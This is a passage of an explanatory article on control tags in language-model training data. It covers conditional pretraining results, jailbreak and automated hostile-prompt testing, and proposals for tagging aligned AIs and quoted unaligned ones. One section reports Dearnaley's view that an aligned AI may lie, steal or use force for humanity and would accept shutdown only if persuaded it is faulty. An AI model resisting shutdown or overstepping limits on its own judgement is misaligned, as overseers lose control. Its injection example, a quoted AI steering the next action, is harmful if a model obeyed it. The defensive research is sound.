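# Control tags in training data for labelling and blocking less trustworthy modes of a language model

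## What is a control tag, and why label bad text instead of deleting it?

A control tag is a marker that developers insert into a language model's training data to describe the text beside it. A tag might mark text as coming from Wikipedia, as rude, or as quoting a machine nobody should trust. The model learns to predict the tags along with the words. After training, software can put a tag in the model's input to get the matching kind of text. When the model produces a tag on its own, software can treat it as a warning about the text that follows and intervene. Researchers first used tags to control style and topic. For safety, tags are mostly of interest as warnings, because untrustworthy output would be much easier to catch if the model labelled it before writing it.

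### Tokens, special tokens and the two stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text $x$ is the product of these single steps:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ means everything before token $i$. During training, the model sees real text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but Melbourne, Sydney and Perth each keep a little, so a random draw will sometimes land on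 one of them. The same goes for ways of writing: an unlikely one still turns up if the model writes enough.

Most tokens stand for bits of ordinary writing. A special token is an extra vocabulary entry that developers reserve for structure. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models lists several. Token 200006 opens a message, and token 200002 marks the end of the answer, where the software should stop generating. The model also writes a special token followed by a word naming a "channel", which is close to a safety label. Text in the "analysis" channel is the model's working notes. OpenAI warns that these notes do not meet the safety standards of the final answer and tells developers not to show them to users.

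Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant with example answers, rewards for outputs they like and penalties for outputs they don't. This second stage is short. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain that current practice leaves alignment and control to the final 1% of training tokens, or to fixes applied while the model is running.

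### Many authors, many modes

Pretraining text comes from many authors, so a model has to learn many ways of writing to predict it, including those of forum quarrels and encyclopedias. A mode is a recognisable way of writing that a model can adopt, such as that of a rude commenter or a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the base model as able to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and invented AI systems. It describes post-training as selecting one of these characters, the Assistant, and refining it.

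After post-training teaches a model to play an assistant, it can still draw on the other characters it learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that when a reply from Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, began with pre-written private reasoning about not revealing a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive in stories about AI takeover. They find it very implausible that post-training rewarded that particular goal, so the likely source is the fiction and commentary in the pretraining data. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour can be explained by such learned characters, but it seems hard to find a better explanation for the paperclip goal.

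Castillo and colleagues put the same point into a formula. Suppose a training corpus mixes two sources, Wikipedia ($W$) and Reddit ($R$). An ordinary model never sees which source a text came from and has to infer it from the text so far, $h$. The probability it gives to a next token $y$ is therefore a blend:

$$P(y \mid h) = P(R \mid h)\,P(y \mid R, h) + P(W \mid h)\,P(y \mid W, h)$$

The first factor in each product is the probability the model currently assigns to being in that source, and the second is how that source would continue. Whoever writes the context controls the first factor. Suppose an insult comes next 20% of the time on Reddit and 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia. If the context points to Reddit with a probability of 5%, the chance of an insult is about 1%. Adding a few Reddit-like sentences might raise the probability of Reddit to 60% and the chance of an insult to about 12%,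 even though the model has learned nothing new.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developers tried to prevent, and many jailbreaks exploit this. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes a jailbreak from a plain harmful request. Testers first send the request unchanged, then send a version reworked with a technique such as role-play, encoding or an instruction to ignore earlier rules, and check whether the system's safety behaviour gets worse. Role-play fits the formula best because it fills the context with evidence for a character who would comply.

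Harmful output doesn't always require a shift in mode, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users sometimes get it by breaking a request into smaller steps. A model could answer each step in its usual helpful voice, so there would be no change of mode for a tag to mark.

### One good sentence and one bad

Suppose the training data contains two replies to a question about buses:

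- after a good tag: "The last one leaves at eleven."
- after a bad tag: "Learn to read a timetable, you idiot."

The model trains on both the polite and the insulting replies, with their tags. Later, software places the good tag at the start of the reply and lets the model continue. Insults did not follow that tag in training, so the model will probably answer politely, although it has learned to write both kinds of reply.

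*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a pretraining method called conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each sentence of a document, or each line of a program. Segments that score at or above a threshold get the good tag, and the others get the bad one. The model then learns the tags and segments together by ordinary next-token prediction, and generation starts after a good tag. In the paper's experiments, conditional training cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten.

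In the formula, the tag replaces the model's guess about the source with a stated value, but only for one segment. Because the tags are inside the text, the model also learns to predict them, and at the start of each new sentence it gives some probability to the bad tag. An insulting conversation would raise that probability. This is again the model's guess about the mode, but now software can read it in one place. The forum essay *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* proposes using this probability to warn of jailbreaks.

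### Where the idea came from

Korbak et al. and Castillo et al. both trace conditional generation to a 2017 paper by Jessica Ficler and Yoav Goldberg. CTRL, which Keskar et al. built at the software company Salesforce, used it at a large scale for the time, with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum, so the codes took almost no work to produce.

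The same opening words then produced different text under different codes. "A knife" began a scene with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the reviews code. Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up an address for a news story about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. The star rating on a review was the closest thing to a good or bad tag. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

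None of this work was aimed at safety. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), a note for the open-data group LAION, came closer. It compared tags to film ratings and "not safe for work" labels, and showed a model that became a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot depending on the labels it was given.

A parallel line of work grew up in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from rewards. The usual method there is to search for the actions that earn the most. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained agents to obey commands of the form "obtain so much total reward in so much time". Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this with the same kind of network that language models use. They took recordings of past behaviour, good and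 bad, and wrote before each action the total reward still to come:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the last step. This number does the job of a tag with many grades. After training, the user writes in a high number and the model produces the actions that would go with it.

Chen and colleagues tested labelling in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key in the first room to open a door two rooms later. They trained only on recordings of random actions. With 1,000 recordings, the model trained with labels succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a model that imitated the same recordings without labels. The labels let the model tell good runs from bad ones, so the bad runs were not a problem.

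### Why not just delete the bad text?

In the same experiment, deletion did about as well as labelling. Chen and colleagues threw away the failed runs and trained a model to imitate the successful ones, and that model reached 69.9%. Labelling did better where data was scarce. With 1% of the available Atari recordings, the labelled model beat every filtered version on three of four games. In Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, the labelled model scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for imitating only the best tenth of the data and 138.9 for imitating all of it unlabelled. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labelled model generalised better because it could learn from every recording, including those unlike the result it was asked for. On their robot-movement tasks, where data was plentiful, filtering often matched or beat labelling.

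So keeping bad examples helps most when good ones are scarce. Korbak and colleagues argue that good text is already a bottleneck for language models, and that removing everything undesirable severely handicaps a model. Deleting a rude post, for example, can also delete a correct fact about engines. However, a game score is a much less noisy label than a classifier's rating of a sentence, so the Atari results support the principle more than they support any particular tag.

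The second reason to keep bad text may matter more for safety. An assistant has to recognise abuse to help a moderator find it, and recognise scams to warn someone about them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models get worse at classifying toxic text when less of it appears in pretraining. But in its own experiments, which removed single tokens rather than whole documents, models could still recognise the removed subject.

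With tags, recognition comes almost free. Keskar and colleagues ran CTRL backwards to ask which source a given text most resembled. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

where $c$ is the code. The model scores the text under each code, and the best score marks the likeliest source. The verdicts were mostly sensible and rather fragile. For "Global warming is a lie." the top match was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. When they removed the full stop, the top match became a forum for simple explanations.

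Labelling leaves the model able to write the bad text, and anyone who bypasses the label has full access to that ability. Deleting the text is meant to keep the model from learning to write it at all.

### What a safety tag has to do

A tag used for safety has to be more reliable than one that only sets the style of a story, which can occasionally fail without much harm. The model must emit the safety tag when the mode it labels begins, software must act on it, and users must not be able to defeat it.

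Whether the model emits the tag depends first on the labeller (the classifier, rule or person that decided which training text got which tag). If the labeller missed one insult in ten, the model has learned that insults sometimes appear without a tag, and it will sometimes produce untagged insults too. The tag also has to come before the harmful sentence, because a tag that comes after is too late to prevent it.

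A control tag blocks nothing unless developers write software that acts on it, which is ordinary engineering. For example, OpenAI labels the analysis channel in gpt-oss, but a developer who ignores the guide can still show the model's working notes to users. The software also needs a rule for handling the tag. It can stop the output when the tag appears, or forbid the tag and make the model choose another token.

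Defeat by a user is the hardest of the three to rule out. A model that tags its own output is acting as a classifier, and *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* concedes that classifiers are hard to defend against carefully chosen inputs and that skilled jailbreakers would probably get through. Castillo and colleagues see a deeper fault in current models, which take instructions and data through a single channel, so a user's text can compete with the controls. Their own model moves the controls out of the text. A separate network reads a list of features that the next passage should or should not have, chosen from a vocabulary of 844, and the text cannot write to that network. When nobody sets the features, the model fills them in from its own prediction of what comes next, which depends on the text so far, so the text can again influence the controls.

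## Does training on good and bad tags reduce bad output?

Training on good and bad tags reduces bad output by a wide margin in small models. The best evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues, who compared the output of the same small network trained with tags, with four other ways of using the same scores, and with ordinary pretraining. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) had reported an experiment on labelling toxic text in pretraining two days earlier. But Korbak and colleagues covered three kinds of bad text, tried more alternatives and attacked the finished models with hostile prompts.

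### From scores to tags

In conditional training, a scorer $R$ decides which tag $c^i$ goes in front of each segment $x^i$ (a sentence or a line of code). Better text scores higher, and $t$ is the threshold:

$$c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}) \right]$$

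where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives and $n$ is the number of segments. The first term in the brackets trains the model to predict each tag, and the second trains it to write a segment that suits the tag.

The tags' usefulness depends heavily on the threshold $t$. For personal information and code style, Korbak and colleagues set it to zero, so a single violation gave a segment the bad tag. For toxicity they set it to a probability of 0.00056. Any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic got the bad tag, and only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag. This strict threshold works for steering because the good tag then marks very clean text, but the bad tag would be useless as an alarm because it would flag nearly every sentence.

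They also left the tags off a random 1% of segments. This made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary untagged text and barely increased their bad output.

During generation, the software started the text with a good tag and masked certain tags by setting their probability to zero. For toxicity and personal information, it masked both good and bad tags, so only the first sentence had a tag, although nearly every sentence in training had one. For Python code, it masked only the bad tag, so the model could write a good tag before each new line, and the software removed these afterwards. The experiments therefore test steering and masking together. They don't test whether the bad tag's probability could serve as a warning, because the software set it to zero without checking it.

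Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the method as an application of Bayes' rule:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of ordinary internet text. The last factor is 1 for a segment that passes the threshold and 0 for one that fails, so a model that follows the good tag perfectly would write as if someone had removed the failing segments from its training data. Deleting bad documents is meant to have much the same effect. If tags work better than deletion, the reason should be that the model learned from more text or that the labels were finer-grained. Finer-grained labels do seem to help, since Korbak and colleagues found that tagging segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

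### Six ways to train the same model

All the models used the design of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that research on efficient training recommended for a model of that size. The toxicity and personal information experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, and the code experiments used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

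Each task had its own automatic scorer:

- **Toxicity.** Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. The score was minus that probability.
- **Personal information.** A program called Scrubadub looked for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and the like, and for names of people and places. The score was minus the number of hits per character.
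- **Python style.** A standard checking tool counted violations of PEP 8, the style guide for Python. The score was minus the number of violations per character.

Ordinary pretraining ignored the scores, and conditional training turned them into tags. Filtering, one of the four other methods that used the scores, threw out every document whose average score fell below a threshold and repeated the rest until the model had seen 3.32 billion tokens. For toxicity, it kept roughly the least toxic quarter of the documents, so the model went through them about four times.

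Unlikelihood training kept the bad segments but trained the model to make them less likely. For each token $x_j$ in a bad segment, it added a term $\alpha \log(1 - \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}))$ to the objective, which grows as the model gives that token less probability. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's contribution by $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$, so that bad segments counted for less. Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting the model's predicted score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the scores affected training, and the researchers tuned them separately for each task.

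### Less bad text, on the scorer's own measure

In the main test, each model wrote 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens with no prompt, and the scorer rated them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) later reused this test on models trained with web addresses as labels.

On toxicity, the ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and the tagged model 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The gap was similar among the worst passages. Scores for conditional training and filtering kept falling throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, so more data would probably have lowered them further.

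Filtering competed closely with tags, coming first or second on every task. Korbak and colleagues write that it beat tags on Python style, although in one caption they call conditional training, the method that uses tags, strictly optimal there. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity sharply but did little for the other two tasks. The two regression methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining.

The toxicity figure is less reliable because the same classifier, Detoxify, was used both to label the training data and to score the results. A model could score well by avoiding whatever Detoxify detects while still being rude in ways it misses. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had avoided this problem by filtering with one classifier and scoring with another. The overlap hardly matters for Python style, where the bad behaviour is breaking the checker's rules. The fall in toxicity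 is too large to dismiss, but human readers might not find a thirteenfold drop in insults.

### The cost in ability

A model could score perfectly on toxicity by writing nothing but full stops, so the researchers also measured what each method did to general ability. Their main measure was the distance from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. They took $N = 4{,}096$ passages that GPT-3 had written and computed

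$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_k)}{\pi_\theta(x_k)}$$

which is larger when the small model gives GPT-3's text less probability. For code they used Codex, a related model, in place of GPT-3. The measure favours ordinary pretraining, because that is how OpenAI trained GPT-3. Among the five methods that used scores, none beat conditional training on both bad output and distance from GPT-3 in any of the three tasks. Filtering paid the largest penalty of all on personal information and Python style.

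They then trained the prose models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and got these averages:

| Pretraining method | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional (tags) | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

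The same network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity removed most of the benefit of pretraining. The tagged models scored within a point of the ordinary ones, which is about how much scores vary between repeated runs. They were also slightly more accurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

Code was the exception. On HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, every method that used scores did worse than ordinary pretraining, though filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or either regression method, and it made the model's prose slightly less varied. The scorer also has to process the entire training set, but Korbak and colleagues consider this a small amount of compute next to pretraining, because a scorer can be much smaller than the model.

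### Tags from the start or tags added late

To test whether tags can be introduced late in training, the researchers took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and used tags for the rest.

The shorter run must have been about 330 million tokens, which is ten per cent of the full training budget of 3.32 billion. The paper gives 330 million in its figures, but 300 million in the description of the setup and 3.3 billion in the discussion of results. The last number is the whole training budget and looks like a slip, which Korbak repeats in his thesis.

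On personal information, the scores were:

- 0.0013 with tags from the start
- 0.0018 with tags for the last half
- 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth

Early tagging also did better on toxicity and Python style. On personal information, Korbak and colleagues describe it as two to three times more effective than the short late run, but their reported scores give a ratio of about 1.8.

They suspect that a model unlearns bad habits less easily than it learns good ones, and cite earlier findings that large models resist forgetting their training data. That may be right, but a model that gets tags late also gets fewer of them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. The late runs were also at a disadvantage because the two tags were new vocabulary entries that the model had never seen. Adding them made both behaviour and ability worse for the first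 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

However, even the shorter run, at 10% of the training budget, was long for fine-tuning. The researchers cite fine-tuning projects that used between 0.1% and 1.6%. If the amount of training matters, tags added in a normal post-training stage would have even less effect than in these runs.

### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

Passages written without a prompt say little about a user who wants bad output. Korbak and colleagues therefore automated the attacker, using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The search began with a pool of prompts, such as unfinished sentences likely to end in an insult, and each round had three steps:

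1. The target model wrote 512 replies to each new prompt $a$, and the scorer averaged how bad they were. Call this average $u(a)$.
2. Software drew four prompts from the pool with weights proportional to $\exp(u(a)/\beta)$, which favours the ones that had worked best.
3. InstructGPT saw those four as examples and wrote 20 more, which went into the pool.

The search added about 200 prompts over ten rounds. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. Software placed a good tag before the hostile prompt and masked the bad tag throughout the reply, and the attacker had no access to these controls.

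Tags also helped here, with average scores up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models after ten rounds of attack on toxicity and personal information. Tagging early also worked better than tagging late. On personal information, the attacker needed ten rounds to push the model with early tags to the level that a model with late tags reached after one.

But the scores kept rising for every method, with no clear plateau by the tenth round. Some rise is inevitable, because the search builds new prompts from the most successful old ones. The lack of a plateau is still worrying, because a determined attacker could try far more than the two hundred prompts in this search.

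The strongest prompts that the researchers list give a less comfortable picture than the averages:

| Task | Ordinary model | Tagged model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

These are average scores for replies to the prompt that worked best against each model, and higher is worse. The tagged model did well on toxicity, although unlikelihood training did far better, at 0.008. On the other two tasks, the tagged model scored worse than the ordinary model. The Python figures are hard to interpret because they include violations in the prompt itself, but the personal-information figures don't have that problem. The most effective prompt there was a list of five numbered email addresses, which makes another address a very likely continuation, whatever tag comes before it.

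An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the worst case matters more than the average for a safety tag. These few examples come from a random search and may not be typical, but they give reason to doubt that "ten times more robust on average" means "ten times harder to break".

### What small models and simple checks can settle

The comparison was possible because the models were small. Training six versions of a model from scratch for each of three tasks, with separate tuning, would be very expensive at the size of a commercial assistant. With models of 124 million parameters, the researchers could change the training method and hold nearly everything else fixed. The result is good evidence that ordinary next-token prediction can teach a model to keep two kinds of text separate when a labeller can tell them apart.

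That last condition was easy to meet because an insult or a phone number usually appears within a single sentence, where a program can find it. A manipulative argument is harder to detect, since every sentence in it may look harmless alone. Python style poses a mild version of this problem, because whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it.

People also have trouble supplying the labels. Korbak cites two projects in which human raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, and points out that scoring gets harder when a model is more capable than the people judging it. Tags based on such judgements would reflect these disagreements. None of the three tasks tests how much label noise the method can tolerate.

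The models were also too weak to show some of the behaviour that a safety tag would target. A network of this size can produce a rude sentence but can't carry out a long deception. The models didn't go through post-training either. Later projects work at a larger scale. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which discusses the tagging experiments as related work, built a synthetic dataset of 300 billion tokens, about 90 times the size of the whole training set used in those experiments.

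### Labels in plain words, and Google's PaLM 2

The earlier experiment by Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia supports the main result with larger models and a different kind of label. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and rated each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. They added an opening phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post" to most samples scoring below 0.1, and a similar phrase labelling the text as toxic to most samples scoring 0.5 or above. They left about 65% of samples unchanged.

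The test measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, across about 100,000 prompts. With the non-toxic phrase before the prompt, this rate was 61% lower than with ordinary pretraining, averaged over four training set-ups with models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Filtering lowered it by 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% with the phrase and 19.6% with filtering.

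Filtering looks much weaker here than in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, probably because the filter was much milder. Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced only the most toxic 4% of samples with clean ones, whereas Korbak and colleagues kept only about a quarter of the documents. A stricter filter did somewhat better in the Nvidia tests, but still worse than labels.

Most of the benefit disappeared without the non-toxic phrase before the prompt. The low toxicity scores in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* likewise came from putting a Wikipedia address at the start of the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that anyone can also use the toxic phrase to ask for toxic text.

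Google also used control tokens in PaLM 2, a large language model it announced in 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite the PaLM 2 technical report as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. If so, developers might not need to label everything, which would make the method cheaper and easier to add to an existing training set. *Dolma* (2024), a paper that describes an open training corpus and reviews how companies document their data, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not report the threshold or the size of the pieces it scored. It also says Google gave too little detail about the control tokens for anyone else to repeat the experiment.

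## How could tags mark an aligned AI, a human or a quoted unaligned AI?

The good and bad tags in these experiments applied one standard at a time, such as toxicity or code style. Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes on the forum LessWrong, has proposed two richer sets of tags. In *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* (November 2023), he suggested a tag for each kind of bad behaviour, such as deceit. In *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (July 2024), he suggested tags for who is speaking. Software could then distinguish an aligned AI, which he defines as one that acts for the good of humanity, from a human or a hostile AI that the aligned AI is quoting. Nobody appears to have tested the speaker tags, so the case for them rests on argument and results from simpler tags.

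### A tag for each kind of behaviour

A classifier would put the deceit tag on pretraining passages where a writer or speaker deceives someone or recommends deceit. Dearnaley proposes similar tags for power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy. Software would mask all these tags during generation.

He thinks the labelling is easier than it sounds, because the classifier only has to catch people who wrote before it existed and weren't trying to evade it. Catching a superintelligent AI in a lie would be much harder. He also says the labelling should cost no more than having GPT-4 read the whole training set once, which would cost less than training a model like GPT-4 on it.

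Deceit seems harder to label than insults. The classifier would often have to guess what the writer knew, since people can write false sentences by mistake and use true ones to commit fraud. Dearnaley wants developers to check a sample of the labels for kinds of deceit that the classifier misses.

Separate tags would let one model follow different rules in different products. A novelist's assistant could write angry characters. The software behind a customer-service bot could mask the angry and rude tags, and flag or end any conversation in which their probability rose. Developers could also lower a tag's probability without forbidding it, so that the model would write in that mode only when the context clearly called for it. Other tags would label whole documents as fiction or high-stakes, since an invented detail that is creative in fiction is a dangerous error in a high-stakes document.

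Dearnaley lists several limits of these tags. Developers have to think of each bad behaviour in advance, so the tags probably wouldn't cover new kinds that a superintelligent AI might invent. A tag that is either present or absent doesn't fit anger well, because people can be slightly angry, although graded tags would help. Every change to the categories also requires a new pretraining run, because the tags are part of the pretraining data, so he suggests testing changes by fine-tuning first.

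### Reporting a lie without telling one

A model that can't lie must still be able to say that someone else lied. Philosophers call this difference between using an expression and talking about it the use–mention distinction.

Dearnaley wants the labeller to tag deceit and the advocacy of deceit, but not warnings about deceit. Suppose an assistant checks invoices and finds that a supplier charged for forty chairs but delivered thirty. It should write, "The supplier lied about the delivery," which is about deceit but isn't deceitful. If the labeller had tagged every sentence about lying, masking the deceit tag would suppress this warning along with the lies, and the assistant would be worse at exposing fraud than a model with no tags.

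Quotations are harder to label. If the assistant accurately quotes the supplier's lie, "We delivered all forty", its report is honest, but a labeller that scores one sentence at a time may detect only the lie. Instructions for making a bomb, however, are just as dangerous when quoted. One rule for quotations can't suit both cases, which is a good reason to give quoted text its own label.

### Three modes and four legal moves

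Dearnaley's 2024 essay takes its title from "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that simple methods with plenty of data and computing power tend to beat carefully engineered ones. Dearnaley starts with the simplest method he can think of, training a model entirely on artificial text in which every character cares only about the well-being of humanity. Such a model would have no selfish character to revert to, but it would also learn nothing about real people and might reject them when it encountered them.

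So he adds humans with ordinary motives. In one of his examples, a starving man takes a carving knife to a park at night and blocks the path of a rich stranger. The model should be able to predict what the man says next without sharing his motives when it helps a user. The training set therefore has two kinds of speaker, humans and aligned AIs, and tags keep them apart. Everything an aligned AI says, does or thinks goes inside a pair of AI tags. When the AI quotes or plays a human, those words go inside a pair of quotation tags, nested within the AI tags. This gives the model three modes, and four tags switch between them:

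| Current mode | Tag | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Opening AI tag | AI |
| AI | Opening quotation tag | Human quoted by AI |
| Human quoted by AI | Closing quotation tag | AI |
| AI | Closing AI tag | Human |

Each of the four tags is a single token, so software can track the mode by checking for those tokens. Of the twelve combinations of four tags and three modes, the software masks the eight that aren't in the table. Inside a quotation, for example, the model can produce only the tag that closes it.

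A text starts in human mode by default. Before each reply, the software adds an opening AI tag, so the model begins in AI mode. If the model produces the closing AI tag, the software ends the reply. The model therefore never writes in plain human mode. It can quote a human, but it can only leave the quotation by returning to AI mode.

The quotation tags are necessary because, without them, the model would have to close the AI tag before quoting anyone, and under this stop rule the software would cut off the reply there. Dearnaley also wants the training set to teach the AI to criticise any bad behaviour it quotes and to break off a quotation before anything dangerous. In his example, an AI begins to quote a bombing suspect on how to trigger a device, stops mid-sentence, and says in its own words that the suspect went on to give incriminating technical details. Tags can't enforce these habits,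 because software can detect that a quotation has begun but only training can make the model end it in time.

The AI tag marks a motive and does not limit behaviour. Dearnaley would let the aligned AI lie, steal or use force if this really served humanity as a whole, much as societies allow police and soldiers to do. He also expects it to allow a shutdown only if people first convinced it that it was faulty and dangerous. He regards both as strengths but accepts that others may not. A developer who wants to know whenever the model lies would do better with a deceit tag, which should appear even when the lie is well meant.

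The clearest failure would be for the model to switch to another fundamental goal without first closing the AI tag. Dearnaley expects this to be extremely rare because a correct training set would contain no example of it, but he wants testers to try to provoke it. He also worries that the model might stay in AI mode and find a specious moral argument for a selfish choice. Software would have nothing to detect, since the text would still read like an aligned AI's reasoning.

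### A tag for quoting an unaligned AI

The scheme covers only humans and aligned AIs. In a footnote, Dearnaley suggests another pair of tags for an aligned AI that is quoting an unaligned one. His example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that would sacrifice anything to make more paperclips. If a user persuades or jailbreaks the model into playing one, the tag would mark the text as untrustworthy, and software could detect the tag and block what follows. These tags would add a fourth mode to the table. The model could enter this mode only from AI mode and leave it only by returning to AI mode.

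He also considers using a single tag for quotations from anything unaligned, human or machine. That would be simpler, but a developer who blocked it would stop the model from quoting a bank robber in a news summary. With a separate tag for unaligned AIs, the developer could block quotations from them and still allow quotations from human villains.

Suppose a user asks the model to play a paperclip maximiser and describe its plan. The model is running as an agent, which means that other software carries out any order or email it writes in the right format. After the opening AI tag, the reply might go like this, with invented probabilities:

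1. The model writes "The machine would say" in AI mode.
2. The tag for quoting an unaligned AI has a 90% probability of coming next. Ordinary words share the other 10%.
3. The tag appears, and the model writes "First, buy the steelworks", followed by a correctly formatted order for 500 tonnes of steel.
4. The model produces the closing quotation tag and is back in AI mode.
5. It adds, "A machine like this would ignore everyone it harmed."

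A developer who wants to block the quotation can mask the tag at step 2. The model must then choose an ordinary word, and might continue with "that it wants every steelworks on Earth". This describes the plan from the outside, much as the AI in the bombing example does. But the model might also write the machine's speech without a tag. Ending the reply at step 2 avoids that risk but would also cut off a harmless short story.

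Another developer might allow the quotation but stop it from triggering any actions. The software that carries out orders would ignore everything between the opening and closing tags, so the user would see the order for steel but no supplier would receive it. Dearnaley calls this "zero access privileges". He proposes it for text in human mode and says quoted humans should presumably have no privileges either. The same rule would suit a quoted unaligned AI.

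Logging is the most permissive policy. The software records when the tag appeared and which prompt led to it, but doesn't block the quotation or any action that follows, such as an order for steel. That would be reckless for an agent, but for a chatbot that can only write text, a log would at least help developers learn how often users bring out this mode, and how.

A reader of Dearnaley's essay pointed out that a user could get round the no-actions policy by copying the quoted text into an agent on their own computer, which would carry out the plan. Anyone who obtained the raw model could also run it without the controls. Dearnaley replied that he had assumed the developer would keep the model private and control the software around it. He suggested building the controls into the code that handles tokens and protecting that code with access controls and digital signatures. This would help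 against tampering, but users could still copy the quoted text into their own agents.

The same reader suggested making the quoted characters less capable than the AI that quotes them. Dearnaley liked the idea but doubted it would be enough alone, since a user could ask for a character as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, or for a large team of such characters.

### What the quotation leaves behind

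Under the no-actions policy, the quoted plan is still dangerous after step 5, because it stays in the context and can affect whatever the model writes next. Dearnaley raises this problem for text in human mode. If the software lets the model write such text and then continue, the text could jailbreak the AI mode that follows.

A quotation could do the same. For example, the quoted AI might end with "The assistant will now place the order." After the closing tag, the model is back in AI mode with full access, and its most likely next line may be the order. The software would carry it out because the tags mark it as written by an aligned AI.

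The training set should make this less likely because it would contain many quotations followed by an AI's criticism, so criticism should be the usual continuation. But a determined user can search for a quotation that produces something else. The software could also delete the quotation from the context before the model continues, but then the model couldn't comment on it, and Dearnaley's design depends on that commentary.

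Blocking is the only one of the three policies that keeps the quotation out of the context, but a user can still paste a similar speech into the prompt.

### How much does a majority vote help?

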